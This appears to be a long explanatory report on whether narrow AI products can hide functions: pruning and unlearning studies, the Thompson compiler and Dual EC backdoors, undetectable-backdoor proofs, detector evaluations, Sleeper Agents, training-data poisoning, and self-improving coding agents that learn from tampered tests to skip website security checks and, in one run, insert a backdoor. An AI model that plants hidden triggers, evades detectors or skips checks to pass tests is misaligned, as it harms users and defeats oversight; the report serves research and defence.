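Each input in their task is a string of ones and zeros, with four control bits and 64 task bits. Each control bit has its own four task bits. When one control bit is on, the network has to determine whether the number of ones among its four task bits is odd or even. When all four control bits are on, the network has to do the same for all 16 of their task bits. The 16-bit problem is very hard to learn directly, but easy for a network that has already learned the four small problems. If p₁ to p₄ are the answers to the small problems, with 1 for odd and 0 for even, the answer to the 16-bit problem is (p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄) mod 2.

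Researchers trained 40 networks on an equal mixture of four small problems and one large one. Within two billion examples, 27 of the networks learned the large problem, and most of those needed fewer than 200 million. Another 40 networks trained on the large problem alone, and none learned it within two billion examples, despite seeing five times as many examples of it. Practice on the small problems made the large one learnable within that limit.

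Michaud and colleagues call the task "fairly contrived" and don't know how many real tasks are like it. If many are, developers may have to train a broad model first to get a good narrow one, and then find a way to extract the part they want. That would be simple if each skill had its own set of neurons, because they could delete the rest, which is called pruning.

Michaud and colleagues tested whether skills separate so neatly by training networks on two unrelated groups of these problems. They measured how much each neuron contributed to performance on the first group, deleted the least useful neurons and trained the remainder a little more. Often some of the skill in the second group survived, and a small amount of training could bring it back. How much survived depended heavily on the network's random starting values.

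They had more success when they prepared the network before pruning it. During extra training on the wanted skill, they added a penalty to the training loss L, so that the network minimised

L + λ Σ ‖θ_g‖,

where θ_g contains all the parameters of neuron g, ‖θ_g‖ is the size of that set of parameters taken as a whole, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This makes it worthwhile for the network to switch off entire neurons that the wanted skill doesn't need. Afterwards the researchers could not recover the unwanted skill, however many or few neurons they deleted. It is the clearest case of a wider ability really going away, but it comes from a tiny network on an artificial task.

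They also compared pruning with distillation and with training from scratch. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the narrow task was to recognise only the even digits, with 97% accuracy. They started from a network with two layers of 1,200 neurons that could recognise all ten digits. Pruning it took less data for a given final size than the other two methods, which could not reliably reach 97% with fewer than 25 neurons.

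In the second comparison, Michaud and colleagues pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, and trained the pruned model on Python files. They also trained new models of various sizes, some directly on the files and others by distillation from the larger Llama-3.1-8B. For a given size and amount of data, the pruned model predicted Python best. This comparison doesn't count the original training of Llama, but a company with a general model has already done that training.

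Surprisingly, after some further training, models from which Michaud and colleagues had deleted random parts did about as well as models that had lost the parts least useful for Python, so there was apparently no separate "Python" section of the network to keep. They tested the pruned models only on Python and did not test the digit networks on odd digits. The results therefore show that pruning makes a good small model, but they don't establish that the model is narrow.

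Distillation produces a narrower system if the student starts with random parameters. The student is then trained only on the teacher's outputs for the narrow task, so it has no way to acquire most of the teacher's other abilities. However, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* shows that misalignment can pass to a student through sequences of numbers. Developers also often have reason to start with a student that already has general training, because it learns better, but such a student has broad abilities of its own.

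How far these methods can go may depend on what general ability consists of. Michaud and colleagues argue that if a general model is a large collection of separate skills, developers should be able to copy out the ones they need. If its competence instead comes from one algorithm that it applies to everything, an equally capable narrow system may be very hard to build. Ngo objects to Drexler that people use the same mental faculties for most of what they do, which points towards the second possibility.

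### Removing knowledge, or leaving it out

Some developers want to remove one dangerous subject from a broad model. They might use unlearning, which is further training that makes the model worse at that subject while trying to preserve the rest of its abilities. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) explains that most methods fine-tune the model on the material it should forget, for instance by adjusting its parameters to make the model less likely to produce that text.

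Knowledge that a model has been trained to unlearn tends to come back. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) cites experiments in which a small amount of fine-tuning restored it, sometimes with harmless data on other subjects. The unlearning had only lightly suppressed the knowledge, so a supplier could undo its own safety measure with a routine update.

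The alternative is to leave the subject out of the training data from the start. Drexler's argument that a system cannot give out information it never took in applies most directly here. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this by using simple rules and trained classifiers to remove documents related to biological threats before training. Glarou and Jaggi write in *DETER* (2026) that the result was substantially more durable than unlearning. Thorough filtering is difficult, though, because unwanted passages often appear inside otherwise useful documents, so removing whole documents also removes good material. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) therefore filters individual tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes.

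Glarou and Jaggi tested how long such gaps last when someone tries to fill them. They trained models from scratch, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They removed the most medical documents, which made up 20% of the training text. Their own method also used some of the removed documents in an extra step after every 50 ordinary training steps, to make the model worse at predicting medical text. They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers from the PubMed database until it predicted such papers as well as a model trained without filtering.

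The results below are for models with about a billion parameters. The middle columns show how much worse each model did on test questions before the fine-tuning, measured by how much less probability it assigned to the correct answers than the unfiltered model did.

| Method | Medicine | Biology | PubMed tokens needed to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | +1.27 | +0.44 | 0.10 million |
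| Filtering documents, then unlearning | +4.69 | +1.13 | 0.15 million |
| Filtering tokens | +3.04 | +1.01 | 0.23 million |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during training | +4.09 | +0.59 | 2.09 million |

The model with unlearning performed worst on medicine before fine-tuning but caught up almost as fast as the model with filtering alone, so a reviewer who tested the models only before fine-tuning would have picked the wrong one. Suppression during training made the gap in medical performance last about 20 times as long as document filtering did, and it damaged performance on biology less than unlearning did. Its advantage over filtering grew with model size, from about threefold in the smallest model, with 113 million parameters.

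Even so, 2.09 million tokens is only roughly 1.6 million words, or about 300 research papers of 5,000 words each, and about 0.01% of the text used to train the model. The model with document filtering alone would have needed only 15 papers. Catching up on PubMed text is easier than passing a medical exam, since some of the improvement may come from learning how such papers are written. On the medical test questions, the suppressed model stayed behind the one with document filtering throughout Glarou and Jaggi's fine-tuning. Still, if a product's parameters are public or stolen, anyone with the right documents and some computing power can start to add the missing knowledge.

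Leaving data out also works only for abilities that depend on recognisable documents, such as medical knowledge, which has its own journals and textbooks. A model can pick up planning or persuasion from novels, emails and almost anything else people write. A developer who wants a differently filtered model for each product has to pay for a new training run every time, which gives up the savings that made foundation models attractive.

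## Can a narrow product hide a function, and can inspection find it?

A product with no abilities outside its task can still have a hidden function within that task. Programmers knew this long before general models wrote code. One programmer built a compiler that produced compromised programs even though its own source code looked clean, and a random number generator that probably had a backdoor became an official standard. Both products were very narrow, but people designed them, so they don't show whether general models do anything similar.

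### Ken Thompson's compiler

A compiler's one job is to translate source code into machine instructions. Ken Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, described how he had given a compiler an extra function that nobody could find by reading the compiler's source code. The text is his lecture for the Turing Award, a leading prize in computing. He gave it in October 1983, according to *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (2023).

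Programmers write the compiler for the language C in C, so they need the old compiler to produce each new one. Thompson began with a harmless consequence of this. Suppose someone wants the symbol \v to stand for a vertical tab, which is character number 11. They have to write the number 11 into the compiler's source once and compile it. After that, they can replace the 11 in the source with \v. The source no longer contains the number, but each new compiler gets it from the previous one.

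A backdoor can pass from compiler to compiler in the same way. Thompson's altered compiler recognised the program that checks passwords at login and compiled it to accept an extra password that he had chosen. It also recognised the compiler's own source code, and inserted both alterations into the new compiler. He could then delete them from the source. A reviewer who read the source of either program would find nothing wrong, and recompiling it with the altered compiler would reproduce the backdoor. Thompson concluded that no amount of "source-level verification or scrutiny" protects people from untrusted code.

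He later confirmed that he had used this compiler inside his company, according to *Trusting Trust*, a page of notes on the lecture. A mistake in the hidden code made the compiler grow by one byte each time it compiled itself. Someone in another department noticed this sign of the backdoor in the finished file and rebuilt the compiler from lower-level code, which unintentionally stopped the backdoor from copying itself.

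If a general model writes the hospital's scan sorter as an ordinary program, clean source code doesn't show that the compiled file the hospital runs is also clean, because an altered compiler could add code that isn't in the source. To check that the file matches the source, a reviewer needs a compiler that the model had no chance to alter. This is one reason people recommend independent rebuilding.

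### The Dual_EC_DRBG standard

Encryption needs secret keys, and computers usually make them with a pseudorandom number generator, a program whose only task is to stretch a little true randomness into a long, unpredictable series of numbers. In June 2006 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, approved four such generators, including Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual EC).

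Dual EC's formula contains two fixed values, P and Q, linked by a secret number. Anyone who has that number can use a small piece of the generator's output to predict everything that follows. Whoever chose P and Q could easily have it, though an honest designer would not have kept it. Anyone else would have to solve a problem that is thought to be infeasible. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015), a history of the standard, describes the number as a skeleton key that is mathematically certain to exist.

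Several people noticed the problem before it became public. In October 2004 John Kelsey of NIST asked a colleague on the project, Don Johnson, where Q came from. Johnson replied that it was in essence the public key for "some random private key". He added that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spying agency, had rejected another way of generating Q, which he was not allowed to discuss in public. By January 2005 two people at the company Certicom had worked out how to use the values as a backdoor. They apparently didn't report it to the standards body they were working with. By Kelsey's account, Niels Ferguson of Microsoft did report it that year.

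Outside cryptographers first found a fault other than the backdoor. In March 2006 Kristian Gjøsteen showed that Dual EC's numbers were slightly biased, and in May Berry Schoenmakers and Andrey Sidorenko improved on his attack. NIST approved the generator a month later without fixing the bias. The obvious fix, releasing far fewer digits at each step, would also have closed the backdoor.

Ferguson and his colleague Dan Shumow finally described the possible backdoor publicly in August 2007, at a conference session for short talks. That November, the security writer Bruce Schneier wrote about their finding in *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?*, saying the weakness "can only be described as a backdoor". NIST kept the generator because it had no evidence that anybody had, or would ever have, the secret number.

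Most cryptographers then considered Dual EC dead, but dozens of commercial software libraries included it. In September 2013 newspapers reported on classified NSA memos, leaked by Edward Snowden, that appeared to confirm the agency had engineered the weakness. That December Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million in a deal that made Dual EC the default in one of RSA's products. In April 2014 NIST removed Dual EC from its draft guidance, citing its own evaluation and a lack of public confidence (NIST, 2014). It published the final version without Dual EC in 2015.

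Inspection partly worked, because outsiders found the weakness in Dual EC by studying the published formula. But they could only show that a key had to exist, not whether the designer had kept it, since nothing in the product revealed that. Ordinary tests didn't help either, because the weakness was part of the standard. A software company that checked its version against the standard would have found a perfect match.

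A later case shows how small such a change can be. In December 2015 Juniper Networks, which makes equipment for secure company networks, announced that an internal review had found unauthorised code in one of its operating systems. *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, a subsequent study of the software, reports that replacing a few constants in the random number generator was enough to make the encryption breakable. Juniper had used Dual EC with its own value of Q, and somebody had replaced that value with another.

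Juniper said in 2013 that its software guarded against the known weakness because a second generator processed Dual EC's output before anything used it. The researchers found that the second generator never ran in the normal configuration. This flaw, which looked like an ordinary programming error, dated from the same 2008 release that introduced Dual EC. The researchers could not establish whether anyone had the key to Juniper's original Q.

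### Functions that nobody planned

Automatic design can also produce hidden functions. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes a circuit that no person designed. Its task was to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, using 100 cells of a chip that software can rewire. The circuit had no clock, and each cell reacted within a few billionths of a second, about 100,000 times faster than the signals.

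A computer generated 50 random wirings, each encoded as 1,800 bits, and loaded them onto the real chip one at a time. It scored each wiring by how much the average output voltage differed between the two tones. It then bred the next 50 from the better ones, with a few random changes. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit worked perfectly as far as Thompson could tell from an oscilloscope. The experiment took two to three weeks.

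To find out which cells the circuit needed, Thompson then traced every path that led to the output and discarded everything else, which left about half the cells and wires. He also held cells at fixed values to see whether the circuit still worked. Only 32 cells mattered, but some of them had no path to the output. Holding one of these at a fixed value badly damaged the circuit's performance. Thompson suspected that they acted through the power supply or through electromagnetic effects on their neighbours. A reviewer who relied on the wiring diagram would have ruled out cells that the circuit depended on.

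The circuit also depended on temperature and on its position on the chip, which nobody had asked for. It worked across the roughly 10°C range that the laboratory had gone through during the experiment. When Thompson warmed the chip to 43°C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the windows, the output began to flicker. When he moved the best wiring to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%.

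*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) reported even odder results from circuits that were supposed to oscillate at a steady 25 kHz. Ten of 20 runs succeeded. Some of the other circuits earned high scores without oscillating stably. They were amplifying radio signals from nearby computers, using the printed tracks on the circuit board as an aerial. Some of the successful oscillators stopped when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. In earlier experiments, circuits had worked only while an oscilloscope was attached.

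The radio shows that a list of a product's connections can miss some of what it can reach. No engineer would have listed a receiver, because nobody had installed one. The experimenters had rewarded a strong signal, and a radio was one way of getting it. Training a neural network also rewards results without specifying how to get them, but software on an ordinary digital computer has far fewer physical effects to exploit than a circuit built from raw transistors.

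### How much testing can cover

If a product accepts few enough inputs, a reviewer can avoid these difficulties by trying them all. An input of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each additional bit doubles the testing time. The times below are based on a rate of a million tests a second.

| Input size | Possible inputs | Time to test all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 65,536 | 0.07 seconds |
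| 32 bits | 4.3 billion | 72 minutes |
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 13 days |
| 48 bits | 281 trillion | 9 years |
| 64 bits | 18 billion billion | 585,000 years |

A million machines working together could try every 64-bit input in seven months, but they would need about ten billion billion years to try every 128-bit input.

Random testing is unlikely to find a hidden function that only one input value triggers. With N different tests, the chance of hitting one particular n-bit input is N / 2ⁿ. At a million tests per second, a trillion tests take about 12 days, and the chance that they include a given 64-bit trigger is 10¹² / (1.8 × 10¹⁹), or about 5 in 100 million.

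A product's purpose is a poor guide to how many possible inputs it has. Adding two 32-bit numbers is about as narrow as a task can be, but the program receives 64 bits, so testing every sum at a million per second would take 585,000 years. A program that estimates how ill a patient is from ten measurements, each rounded to one of eight levels, has a task that is much harder to define. But its input is only 30 bits, so at the same rate a reviewer could record its answer to every possible combination of measurements in 18 minutes. A narrow purpose doesn't make a product easier to inspect unless it also keeps the input space small. The scan sorter's purpose is narrow, but its input space is enormous because a single slice takes up more than three million bits.

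This suggests a way to make some products easier to inspect. Ordinary software outside the product could round or shorten the inputs before the product receives them, much as it can cut the output down to a single number. The product would be less accurate as a result, and for a head scan the loss would be too great, because a small bleed would disappear with the detail.

The arithmetic assumes that the product keeps no memory between inputs. If it stores s bits, its answer can depend on both the memory and the new input, so there are 2ⁿ⁺ˢ combinations. A product with 32-bit inputs and a 32-bit counter has as many cases as one with 64-bit inputs and no memory. The counter could let the product behave well for the first million patients and then change. If the product can read the date, the tester has to vary that too. Temperature can also be an input, as it was for Adrian Thompson's circuit.

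Trying every input also helps only if the reviewer can recognise a wrong answer, which is simple for addition. For the ten-measurement program, a doctor would have to judge a billion imaginary patients, or somebody would have to write a rule that judges them automatically. Some requirements concern how outputs relate to each other. No individual number from Dual EC was wrong, because the requirement was that nobody could predict the next one.

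### What "undetectable" means

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that for some backdoors in neural networks, no inspector can do better than brute force. The proof relies on assumptions that most cryptographers accept. In their example, a bank hires an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company plants a backdoor, then sells applicants a service that tells them how to change a few digits of the amount they request so that the model approves them. The bank can easily measure the model's accuracy but may never discover the backdoor.

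The definition compares two training procedures, an honest one and one that plants a backdoor. Suppose an inspector has some method D that takes a model and outputs 1 if it looks suspicious. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every method that runs in a feasible time, the difference

|P(D = 1 for a backdoored model) − P(D = 1 for an honest model)|

is too small to be of any use. What the inspector is allowed to look at makes a large difference, and the paper has separate results for an inspector who can only send the model queries and for one who can see all its parameters, or weights.

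The result covers every classifier, meaning any model that sorts inputs into categories, when an inspector can only submit inputs and read the outputs. Someone can plant a backdoor so that the inspector cannot feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored model and the clean original disagree, even by querying both. This requires only that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most modern encryption depends on the same assumption. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the backdoor stays hidden from someone who examines the weights, and the paper's method isn't designed to hide it from them.

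The result for an inspector who has the weights is more surprising but covers far fewer models. An inspector with the complete network and its training data can still be unable to tell whether it contains a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for two kinds of small network with one hidden layer, in which the first layer has fixed random weights and training adjusts only the last layer. The proof for one kind assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are high-dimensional grids of points, are hard to solve, while the proof for the other assumes that a hidden pattern in random data is hard to find. The lattice problems also underlie encryption meant to withstand quantum computers.

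Most networks in use do not fit this description, because training changes all their layers. The paper presents its result as a proof of concept. The design also has a weakness, because anyone who sees one input that activates the backdoor can work out how to activate it on others. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, add that one of the 2022 backdoors is weaker than it appears, because an attacker without the key can find inputs that fool the model even more effectively than those the key provides.

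Their own result is stronger and covers deeper networks. The first layer must again be random and fixed, and it must compress the input from n numbers to m. The later layers can be trained as usual, but small changes in their input must not cause very large changes in the output, and large changes must not cause very small ones. For these networks, even an inspector with unlimited computing power cannot do much better than guess. The honest and backdoored models differ by at most ε, which is roughly √(m/n), so it shrinks as compression increases. If ε were 0.01, an inspector given one of the two at random would identify it correctly at most 50.5% of the time.

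This backdoor lets its owner find pairs of very different inputs that produce almost the same output. In the published demonstration, the owner could alter a picture of an ankle boot while keeping the network's output nearly the same. Nobody without the key can feasibly find such a pair. Bogdanov and colleagues note that the key could also have a legitimate use, since developers could prove they own a network by showing that they hold its key. They also discuss a 2024 extension to language models, which they consider far from practical. It depends on a way of scrambling programs that requires a great deal of computation, and even models without a backdoor have to contain scrambled parts.

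Inspectors may still find the backdoor in an ordinary scan sorter, since the theorems show only that no method can work on every model. But a clean inspection report can't rule out a backdoor by someone with enough skill. In the 2022 result about networks whose weights are open to inspection, the dishonest trainer uses the prescribed data and method, and tampers only with the random numbers. The customer could prevent that by supplying the random numbers and demanding proof that the trainer used them. This works if the trainer provides only computing power, as Goldwasser and colleagues note, but it is much harder when the trainer also provides the expertise. A general developer that designs the whole product provides both.

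### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A user may be able to protect against a backdoor without finding it. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them.

Their starting point is an old method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers from 0 to 99, wrapping around to 0 after 99, and gives wrong answers for a randomly scattered 15% of inputs. Asking for 7 + 5 directly might hit one of the bad inputs, so the user picks a random number, say 88, and asks for 7 + 88, which is 95, and 5 − 88, which wraps around to 17. The user then asks for 95 + 17 and gets 12. Each of the three questions has a 15% chance of hitting an error, so the final answer is right at least 55% of the time. After many repetitions with different random numbers, the most common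 answer is almost certainly correct.

Planting an error at 7 + 5 gains an attacker nothing, because the program almost never receives that question. A simpler defence makes small random changes to the input and averages the results. This often helps against attackers who can only make small changes to an input, but an attacker who builds the model can make it wrong on all the inputs near the chosen one. The 2024 method instead queries the model across the full range of ordinary inputs, where it has to be accurate to pass its acceptance test.

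Most questions, however, can't be split into others whose answers add up to the right one. The paper's proofs cover tasks whose correct answers nearly follow a linear or polynomial formula, or are given by a simple yes-or-no function from a class that includes shallow decision trees. These assumptions are about the task, not the model, so the user doesn't have to trust the developer for them. A product that predicts the cost of a delivery from its weight and distance might qualify. Nobody has shown that judging a head scan does, and there is no obvious way to turn one patient's scan into several random scans whose scores add up to the right score.

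### Catching the trigger when it arrives

Another approach is to examine each input once the product is in use. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) use a game to analyse when this can succeed. An attacker chooses a function f, and a trigger input is then chosen at random. The attacker produces a second function that gives a different answer on the trigger but agrees with f on all but a fraction ε of ordinary inputs. The defender receives either f with an ordinary input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to decide which it is.

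With unlimited computing power, the defender's chance of success depends on how flexible the functions are, as measured by their VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that functions of that type can label in every possible combination. A rule that flags every reading above some cut-off has a VC dimension of 1, because it can never flag the lower of two readings without also flagging the higher one. The defender's risk of failure grows in proportion to the VC dimension multiplied by ε. The successful method is to learn from many ordinary inputs what the product should answer, take a majority vote among several such predictions, and reject the new input if the product's answer differs from the vote.

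Rarity therefore helps the defender here. A trigger that occurs once in a billion billion inputs will escape any test in advance, but it makes ε tiny, so the product's other answers are reliable evidence of what it should have done. The defence is computationally efficient for types of function that a computer can learn efficiently, but under cryptographic assumptions it is not efficient for general programs of moderate size. For decision trees, if all inputs are equally likely, the defender can check an input in about the time it takes to run the tree once.

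These results favor narrow products that are also simple in form. A short decision tree is much easier to defend than a large network that does the same job, however narrow that job is. But the game selects the trigger at random, whereas real attackers can usually choose it. According to the paper, an attacker with that choice would find it too easy to hide a backdoor.

### What detectors have found in practice

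The largest test of practical detectors was TrojAI, a programme started in 2020 by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. Government laboratories trained collections of models, some with backdoors, and university and company teams wrote software to identify those with backdoors. The laboratories then ran the software on models the teams had not seen. The final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), gives reason for optimism about detecting backdoors in small models but pessimism about large ones.

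Two methods did best. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running it. It is fast, and worked best on small models when the inspector had a reference set of similar models. In large networks, the traces of a backdoor became too faint to stand out. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model to find an input that makes it misbehave. It takes far more computing but was arguably the most successful method in the programme, especially as the models got larger.

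The scan sorter would be a fairly good candidate for weight analysis if it were a small network. The hospital would still need reference models, and if the same general developer had trained them, they might all have the same hidden function. Detectors also do not transfer easily between fields. The teams had to do a lot of work to adapt image methods to language, and a method that worked in one field often failed in the other.

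TrojAI also found that models often develop what the report calls "natural" trojans, weaknesses that resemble backdoors but that nobody planted. A network might learn to recognise cows by the grass behind them, and an attacker can exploit that shortcut just like a planted trigger. Natural trojans make it harder to accuse anyone of sabotage, but a detector that finds them is still useful, since the hospital wants to know about a dangerous shortcut whatever its origin. According to Reese and colleagues, nobody yet knows how to remove a backdoor completely without damaging the model. They describe large language models as a security crisis because there are so many possible texts and a trigger can be an idea or the course of a conversation.

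Several studies since then have had better results with language models, mostly small ones. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a detector that examines how fine-tuning changed a model's parameters. It flagged every backdoor in the study. At first it also flagged two clean models that had learned at a quarter of the usual speed, but adjusting for the overall size of the parameter changes removed these false alarms. Backdoored models then scored between 1.3 and 12 times the threshold for suspicion, depending on the model family. The threshold for one family was based on a single clean model, so the false-alarm rate for that family is largely unknown.

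Methods that need only the model's answers find much less. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) fed the answers of six models back to them as new questions, to see whether this would produce a trigger. It did in 2.16% of attempts, compared with 0.83% when the researchers repeated the same question. The best result for a single model was 7%, and neither method found anything in one of the others. Another proposal is to let a model generate text freely, in case the text contains a trigger the model has memorised. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried this on a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it.

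A search can find a trigger that works without finding the one somebody planted. The search method in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) produced mostly meaningless strings of characters that looked nothing like the original triggers. On 712 harmful questions, the average success rate of these strings at making the models misbehave was less than 5% below that of the originals. A supplier that blocked only the strings an inspector had found would leave the original trigger working. Repairing the model itself is possible but can make it perform worse. In *BackFlush* (2026), one repair method cut the success rate of triggers from 95–99% to 1–4%, but it made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

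Checking inputs during use has also improved. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) compared a new detector with older ones on language models. All of them worked when the trigger was simple and the model had learned it well. When the trigger depended on a complex context, two older detectors that look for unusual internal activity did barely better than chance, while the new one was almost perfect. The older detectors also did worse on a model trained to hide the signs they rely on. This is a bad sign for any fixed test, because a developer with access to the test can train a model against it.

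In all these studies, the researchers planted the backdoors themselves, so they could count how many their detectors missed. A hospital would not know whether its product had a backdoor. Suppose one product in 1,000 has one, and a detector catches every backdoor but also flags one clean product in 100. Among 100,000 products, it would flag 100 with backdoors and 999 without, so about ten out of eleven alarms would be false. To tell the real alarms from the false ones, someone would have to find the trigger and show what it does, which *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* calls "the hard problem".

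## Do general models put hidden functions into the code they write?

People can get a general model to write code with hidden functions, either by training it to do so or by tampering with its training data. The evidence that released models do this when nobody intended it is weaker, and much of it comes from companies with a commercial interest in the answer.

How a model comes to write hidden functions matters to a hospital that buys its scan sorter from a company that used a general model to build it. If somebody has to train the model to do this, the company can prevent it by guarding its training process. If tampered data is enough, the company also has to check whatever its model learns from. If ordinary training can produce the behaviour by accident, keeping attackers out won't solve the problem.

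Researchers who plant a behaviour in a model know exactly what is there and can measure it well, but they learn nothing about how common it is outside the laboratory. Testing released models can reveal behaviour that does occur there, though testers can rarely find out what caused it.

### Flaws that researchers trained in

The best-known experiment is *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere published in January 2024. They trained language models to write sound code when the prompt stated one year and to insert exploitable flaws when it stated another. They then gave the models the usual safety training of the time, including fine-tuning on good answers and reinforcement learning (rewarding answers that score well). The models still wrote flawed code when the trigger year appeared. The behaviour persisted most in the largest models and in those also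 trained to reason about deceiving their trainers.

In a related test, the team searched for prompts that made a backdoored model misbehave and trained it to behave well on those prompts. This training can teach a model to recognise its real trigger more precisely, so that it passes more tests and keeps the backdoor.

*Sleeper Agents* showed that safety training can leave a backdoor in place. The researchers had created the backdoor with examples written for that purpose, so the paper did not show that one would arise by itself. A company that adapts another developer's general model can't count on further training to remove a backdoor that is already there.

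In later experiments, 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, according to *AI Integrity*, a policy report on protecting AI models from secret changes (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026). A separate study of 24 models found that larger ones learned malicious behaviour from a little poisoned data faster than smaller ones did, even though a larger model's additional training text might have been expected to dilute the poison.

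An inspector who reads a random sample of the training data will probably miss such small amounts, just as random tests miss rare triggers. Automatic filters may not help much either. In the Phantom Transfer study, researchers told a language model exactly how an attack worked and what behaviour it produced, but the model still failed to filter out the poisoned examples. Other researchers found that a model can learn both a trigger and the bad behaviour by generalising from related examples, even when neither appears in the training data. These findings concern backdoors in general, not only those that affect code.

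A trigger can arise without researchers designing it. Dubiński and colleagues found that their models gave misaligned answers mainly in contexts that resembled the training data. They repeated the experiment on GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, this time mixing insecure code into the training data. Both models looked fine in the standard test, regardless of the share of insecure code. When the instructions suggested a coding task, misaligned answers appeared and became more frequent as that share grew. The team measured answers to general questions, so the result doesn't show how often the models would sabotage a program.

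### Agents that learn from tampered tests

An attacker may not need to tamper with the model's training. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, 2026) examines whether coding agents could do something similar to Ken Thompson's idea of a compiler that passes a backdoor on to its successors. A coding agent consists of a general model and the instructions and tools around it. Some experimental agents improve themselves by rewriting those instructions and tools.

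The agent tries to solve a set of programming tasks, and automatic tests score its solutions. It then reads the record of what went wrong, edits its own tools or instructions, and tries again as a new version. The model's parameters stay the same throughout. Roesner and Kohno played an attacker who controls only the tasks and tests. In their tampered set, a program could pass only if it skipped the security check that confirms it has connected to the genuine website and not to an impostor.

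After several rounds, each agent solved ten new tasks, three times each, that offered no reason to skip the check. The experiment used three agents (the Darwin Gödel Machine, SICA and Hyperagents) and several underlying models. In seven of the 11 runs with tampered tests, all 30 new solutions skipped the check. No solution skipped it in the other four runs or in the eight runs with untampered tests.

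The same model could be safe in one agent and unsafe in another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote no unsafe solutions in the Darwin Gödel Machine, but all 30 of its solutions were unsafe in every run with SICA and Hyperagents. The Darwin Gödel Machine was also the hardest agent to corrupt. Its original instructions tell it to look for general improvements rather than changes that suit only particular tasks. Roesner and Kohno had to alter these instructions before the attack worked with any model, which a real attacker couldn't have done. They left the self-improvement instructions of the other two agents unchanged.

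The behavior was hard to remove once an agent had acquired it. Roesner and Kohno let one corrupted version of each agent keep improving itself on different tests. The table shows how many of 30 new solutions were unsafe afterwards.

| Tests used for further improvement | Darwin Gödel Machine (altered) | SICA | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same tampered tests | 29 | 30 | 29 |
| Untampered version of those tests | 28 | 30 | 30 |
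| General security tests | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| Tests written to undo this tampering | 8 | 0 | 0 |

Only the last set helped much, and the people who wrote it knew exactly what had gone wrong. A company that merely suspected a problem would probably have to rely on something like the general security tests.

Automatic review did not stop the habit from forming. SICA submits each proposed change to a committee of three language models. With Qwen3.5-397B as the underlying model, all three reviewers approved skipping the check everywhere and objected only to complexity and a lack of testing. With Sonnet 4.5, the agent flagged the new instruction as a "security anti-pattern" and proposed to soften it, but the committee only asked for simpler wording, and the instruction stayed. Roesner and Kohno then added a reviewer devoted to security. It approved the first change because the agent would otherwise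 fail its tests, and half of the new solutions were unsafe. It rejected the next change, and all solutions after that were safe.

A skipped check is a hidden function but not a backdoor, because it needs no trigger. Roesner and Kohno also tried to produce a backdoor that would make a program return the whole collection, instead of one record, when a request contained a certain word. At first, the example solutions contained the backdoor but the tests did not reward it. In four runs with two models, the agents put the backdoor into none of their new programs.

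The researchers then changed the hidden tests so that programs needed the backdoor to pass. In one run of the altered Darwin Gödel Machine with Qwen3.5-397B, the best-scoring agent put the backdoor into 12 of 30 new programs (40%), and most of the other 18 were too broken to run. A second run with the same model produced no backdoors. None of the other combinations they tried, including SICA and Hyperagents, developed a general habit of writing the backdoor.

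This is probably because programmers often skip the website check for legitimate purposes, so the models had seen it many times and readily applied it elsewhere. They mostly treated the backdoor as specific to the tasks they were given. Results for two other familiar shortcuts fell between these two. Agents skipped verifying digital signatures in 15 to 43 of 48 new solutions, depending on the agent. They loaded files unsafely in 9 to 30 of 30, though two of the three agents used a less dangerous variant.

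These results show that tampered tests can corrupt an agent whose underlying model is sound, but not that anyone has done it. As far as Roesner and Kohno know, nobody uses these agents to write software for customers. Their test sets also contained only tampered tasks, and they don't know whether a few bad tasks among many good ones would have any effect. The flaw is easy to spot, and much less stealthy than Thompson's compiler, because the instruction is in plain text and standard scanning tools would find the result.

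Still, the experiment suggests that this could happen without an attacker. If a company's internal test servers are set up so that the security check always fails, its agent has the same reason to learn to skip the check. The company could then ship a scan sorter that accepts updates from an impostor.

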